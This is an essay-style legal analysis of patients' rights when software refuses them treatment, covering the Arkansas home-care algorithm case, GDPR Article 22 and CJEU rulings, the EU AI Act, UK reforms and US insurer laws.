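Colin Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a report for The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Nurses in her state used their own judgement to set patients' hours of care until 2016, when the state began using software to calculate the hours from answers to a long list of questions asked by a nurse. Dobbs's care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved, and the nurse who visited her couldn't explain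 the cut.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people who had lost hours of home care, and the case forced the state to reveal how the system worked. The software vendor had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The system had also miscoded cerebral palsy, so it miscalculated hours for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the method because officials had not followed the proper procedure to adopt it.

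Nurses were involved in every assessment, but they could not review the results effectively because they could not see how the software reached them or change them. An ordinary appeal might have won Dobbs more hours by showing how much help she needed, without revealing that the same coding error had cut other people's care.

The lawyers could find the fault because they had many clients to compare, legal power to demand the details, and time to work through them. Most patients who are refused a drug have none of these. A hospital could partly make up for this by comparing its successful appeals and rechecking a random sample of uncontested exclusions. This would reach some of the 37 patients whom appeals do not help.

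## What the law gives a patient who is refused treatment

The Arkansas ruling was about how officials had adopted the algorithm, not whether people have a right to challenge its decisions. European Union law includes such a right, but whether a patient can use it depends mostly on what a clinician did before the refusal.

Suppose a hospital's model uses a woman's genetic profile to estimate her chance of responding to a drug, and she receives a letter telling her she is unsuitable. The hospital could have reached that decision in three ways:

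- The software applied a cut-off and sent the letter itself.
- A clinician signed the letter after looking only at the software's output.
- A clinician considered the output along with her scans, her other medicines and her earlier treatments, and decided against the drug.

The wording of the letter could be the same each time, and she probably has no way of knowing which of these happened.

### Article 22 and genetic data

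Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Being refused a drug that might have worked should count as significant. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) takes the same view of software that selects breast cancer treatment.

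Although the paragraph speaks of a right, patients do not have to invoke it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), held that it is a prohibition in principle. An organisation that makes such a decision therefore needs one of the three exceptions in paragraph 2:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
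- The person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, an organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide the safeguards, and the Court held that these must include the same three rights.

Paragraph 4 is stricter about sensitive data, including genetic and health data. Even when one of the exceptions applies, an organisation may not base a solely automated decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented, or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must also have suitable safeguards. A private clinic could not justify an automated refusal solely on the basis of its contract with the patient.

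Hospitals usually rely on a different part of the GDPR, which lets them process health data to provide care. Paragraph 4 does not allow solely automated decisions on that basis. A hospital can therefore test a patient's genes lawfully but still break the law if it lets software alone refuse her the drug.

Most hospitals would therefore probably have to rely on explicit consent. The patient would have to agree specifically to the automated decision, not just to a blood test. Van Kolfschooten doubts that this protects patients much, because they depend on the hospital and may not feel free to refuse, and because the information may be too complicated for them to understand. Unlike informed consent in health law, consent under the GDPR does not require access to an alternative treatment. A patient could refuse automation and find that the hospital has no other way to assess her.

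### When a score counts as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that in those circumstances, calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

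The same gap could arise in medicine. Suppose an outside laboratory's software classes a patient as unlikely to respond to a treatment, and the hospital's doctors nearly always follow that classification. By the Court's reasoning, the laboratory may have made a decision under Article 22, even though a doctor signed the letter refusing treatment. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority discussed the judgment's consequences for AI and compared credit agencies to AI systems that help prepare decisions.

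Van Kolfschooten thinks the judgment allows a broad reading of Article 22, but that the article's use in medicine will depend on what the clinician contributes in each case. She also reports guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, that human involvement must be meaningful and that the person involved must be able to change the decision. On that reading, a clinician's signature does not remove a decision from Article 22 if the clinician examined nothing before signing.

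A patient could find it hard to prove that the doctor drew strongly on the score. The Court did not say how often someone has to follow a score to meet that standard, and the frequency alone can mislead. In the hypothetical clinic, 480 of the 520 exclusions are correct. A doctor who examined every case and never made a mistake would uphold 92% of them, close to the 100% upheld by a doctor who signed everything. A more accurate test would make the difference even smaller. The patient would need evidence of what the doctor did, such as how long they spent on the case and which records they opened.

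Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that classifies clear cases itself and refers only borderline ones to a doctor. If a hospital used a genetic score this way, a patient just below the cut-off might get a careful review while one far below it got none. The second patient would have a good claim under Article 22, even though doctors reviewed other patients' cases.

### An explanation the patient can use

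An Austrian phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the check, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that someone in CK's position is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not count as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

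That kind of explanation could work well for a genetic model. Suppose the hospital offers the drug to patients who score at least 0.50, and the woman in the example scored 0.46. The hospital tells her that another medicine on her record lowered her score by 0.08, so without it she would have scored 0.54. If she stopped taking that medicine last year, she has a strong case against the refusal. If only a different genetic variant could have raised her score enough, she knows she would have to look for a laboratory error.

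The Court's standard also rules out an explanation that merely sounds reasonable, so the Justifiable AI that Muralidharan and colleagues proposed would not meet it. But the judgment does not mention error rates, so a hospital could explain a patient's score to her clearly without telling her what share of excluded patients would have responded to the treatment.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted CK to have more information, including a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. In medicine, such a list might expose a fault like the one in the MINDACT trial, but it would contain other people's data. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold such data or a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National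 law cannot contain a general exemption for trade secrets like the one in Austrian law.

Patients have a separate right to get a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. This right applies whether a computer or a person made the decision, so the woman can use it in all three situations. The copy might reveal a swapped tube, for example if it lists a sample from a day when she was not at the clinic. But if the laboratory read her genes correctly, there may be no mistake in the data to correct.

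| Under the GDPR | Software decides alone | Clinician signs without examining the case | Clinician weighs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the decision solely automated? | Yes | Probably | Probably not, unless the output still settles the matter |
| Explanation of how the software used her data | Yes | Probably | Not under the rules on automated decisions |
| Human intervention and a right to contest | Yes, if an exception makes the decision lawful | Probably, on the same condition | Not under Article 22 |
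| A copy of her data and correction of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If no exception applies, the automated decision was unlawful from the start, and she can complain to the data protection authority.

Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, may also weaken their legal claim to an explanation, because the decision is no longer purely automated. Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 for this reason. A hospital that believes a signature is enough may not tell the patient that it used software.

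A patient whose doctor really did weigh the evidence still has patients' rights under national law. According to van Kolfschooten, these include the right to see one's medical file and to be told about alternative treatments. She thinks informed consent is a much stronger right than the GDPR's right to an explanation, because courts have worked out what informed consent requires and hospitals have procedures for it. These rights can help a patient question the doctor, but they do not oblige the doctor to explain the software's logic.

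### Contesting a decision without changing it

Even a patient protected by Article 22 may not get the drug. Van Kolfschooten concludes that objecting to automation does not guarantee a different outcome, observing that a patient may express her point of view but nobody has to act on it. If she asks for human intervention, the person who intervenes can simply confirm the refusal, and the hospital might even use another automated process to settle her challenge. The patient also has no right to a human decision in place of the automated one, because a person may become involved only at the end.

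The wording of Article 22 supports her. It sets no standard for deciding whether a challenge should succeed, and does not require the person who hears it to be independent of the hospital. The Court insisted that people must be able to exercise their rights effectively, which makes an empty reply harder to defend, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it was deciding what information CK should get, not what had to happen after she objected. The moral case for a right to contest supports a duty to reconsider the decision properly, but Article 22 does not explicitly state one.

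The law can also be too slow to help. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to such a request, and two more if it is complex. One of the leukaemia patients in the European interviews started treatment the day after arriving at hospital. Going to court takes far longer. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. CK won a binding decision in October 2019, but more than five years later the Austrian courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. A patient with early Alzheimer's disease could pass the stage at which lecanemab is an option while waiting for an explanation.

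In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, they could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act and will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. It would matter more for loans than for refusals of treatment based on genetic data, because a contract alone would still not justify an automated decision that used such data.

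### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that used such a rule to refuse treatment to everyone with two copies of APOE4 would therefore fall outside it. The GDPR could still apply, because Article 22 covers any automated processing.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 26, a hospital using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover much of what a reviewer needs, but experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that reviewers will catch most mistakes just by being aware of the bias.

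Article 14 places duties on developers but does not entitle a patient to a review of her own case. If she thinks someone has broken the Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority.

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so the right could help a patient whose doctor weighed the AI system's output with other evidence. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, which leaves most solely automated decisions to the GDPR.

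But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. A hospital's treatment-prediction software would normally be high-risk under Annex I, so Article 86 would not apply to it.

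Commentators describe the Act's right to an explanation differently. Ankolekar writes that the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give explanations, and treats this as a legal basis for patients to question medical recommendations. Van Kolfschooten writes that the right excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. Her reading matches the official text if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

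Some refusals of treatment do fall under Annex III, which includes AI used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for healthcare services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that assesses applications for healthcare and determines whether an outside body should examine them in depth. The Commission considers this system high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward an application. Another example is software that checks eligibility for preventive screening, such as a mammogram.

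A patient could argue that a public hospital's model does the same thing when it rules out a drug. That would make it harder to distinguish eligibility for a service from medical suitability for a treatment. The European Commission's examples of emergency triage under Annex III include only systems that perform no clinical assessment, which suggests that it wants to leave clinical judgement to the medical device rules. The Commission's fuller guidance, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), was still open for comment when the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarised it in *Essential Services Spotlight*.

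Annex III covers AI that private insurers use to assess risk and set prices for health insurance, but the Commission places software for managing claims outside that category. An insurer could therefore use AI to refuse payment for a drug on genetic grounds without owing the patient an explanation under Article 86. Ploug and Holm's reasoning, however, would entitle such a patient to more information.

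Patients will also have to wait for the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, because the 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and postpones the sections of the Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems under Annex III do not apply until December 2027. A hospital or public body could reasonably argue that it owes nobody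 an explanation before then.

### Britain keeps the ban for genetic data

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. For most kinds of personal data, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated decision. But as safeguards, they must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

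A patient refused treatment because of her genes loses less than most people under this change, since the restriction still applies to sensitive data, including genetic and health data. A solely automated decision still needs either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority.

The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health. It would therefore help the patient's case if a doctor had signed off a genetic prediction without adding anything to it. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account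 but do not have to follow them.

### American law follows the insurer

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known law on genetics, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, stops health insurers from using genetic information to decide who can have cover or what they pay for it, and stops employers from using it to decide whom to hire or dismiss. It does not regulate a doctor's choice of treatment. Insurers may also use a genetic test result to decide whether to pay for a treatment, provided they ask for no more information than they need. For example, an insurer that covers a cancer drug only for patients with the matching mutation can ask to see the test result.

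Recent state laws regulate how insurers refuse to pay for care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on data about a group. It may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, because the law reserves that decision for a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues.

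A genetic prediction would probably satisfy the rule on group data, since it combines results from earlier patients with the patient's own genetic variants. But an insurer that looked at her genotype and ignored the rest of her record would be taking a risk.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, more directly targets refusals that nobody has examined. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an algorithm. The law sets no minimum time for the review, so a director could still try to approve refusals quickly.

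Neither state's law helps a patient whose hospital decides not to offer her a drug. But if her insurer refuses to pay for it, she may have a stronger right than Article 22 provides. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private health plans must allow an internal appeal and then, for refusals that involve medical judgement, a review by an independent organisation, whose decision the insurer must accept.

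An American with two copies of APOE4 who wants lecanemab can look for a doctor willing to prescribe it, because the US indication has no genetic limit, and can appeal if the insurer will not pay. The European label excludes patients with the same genotype, even if they obtain a full explanation and a careful human review.
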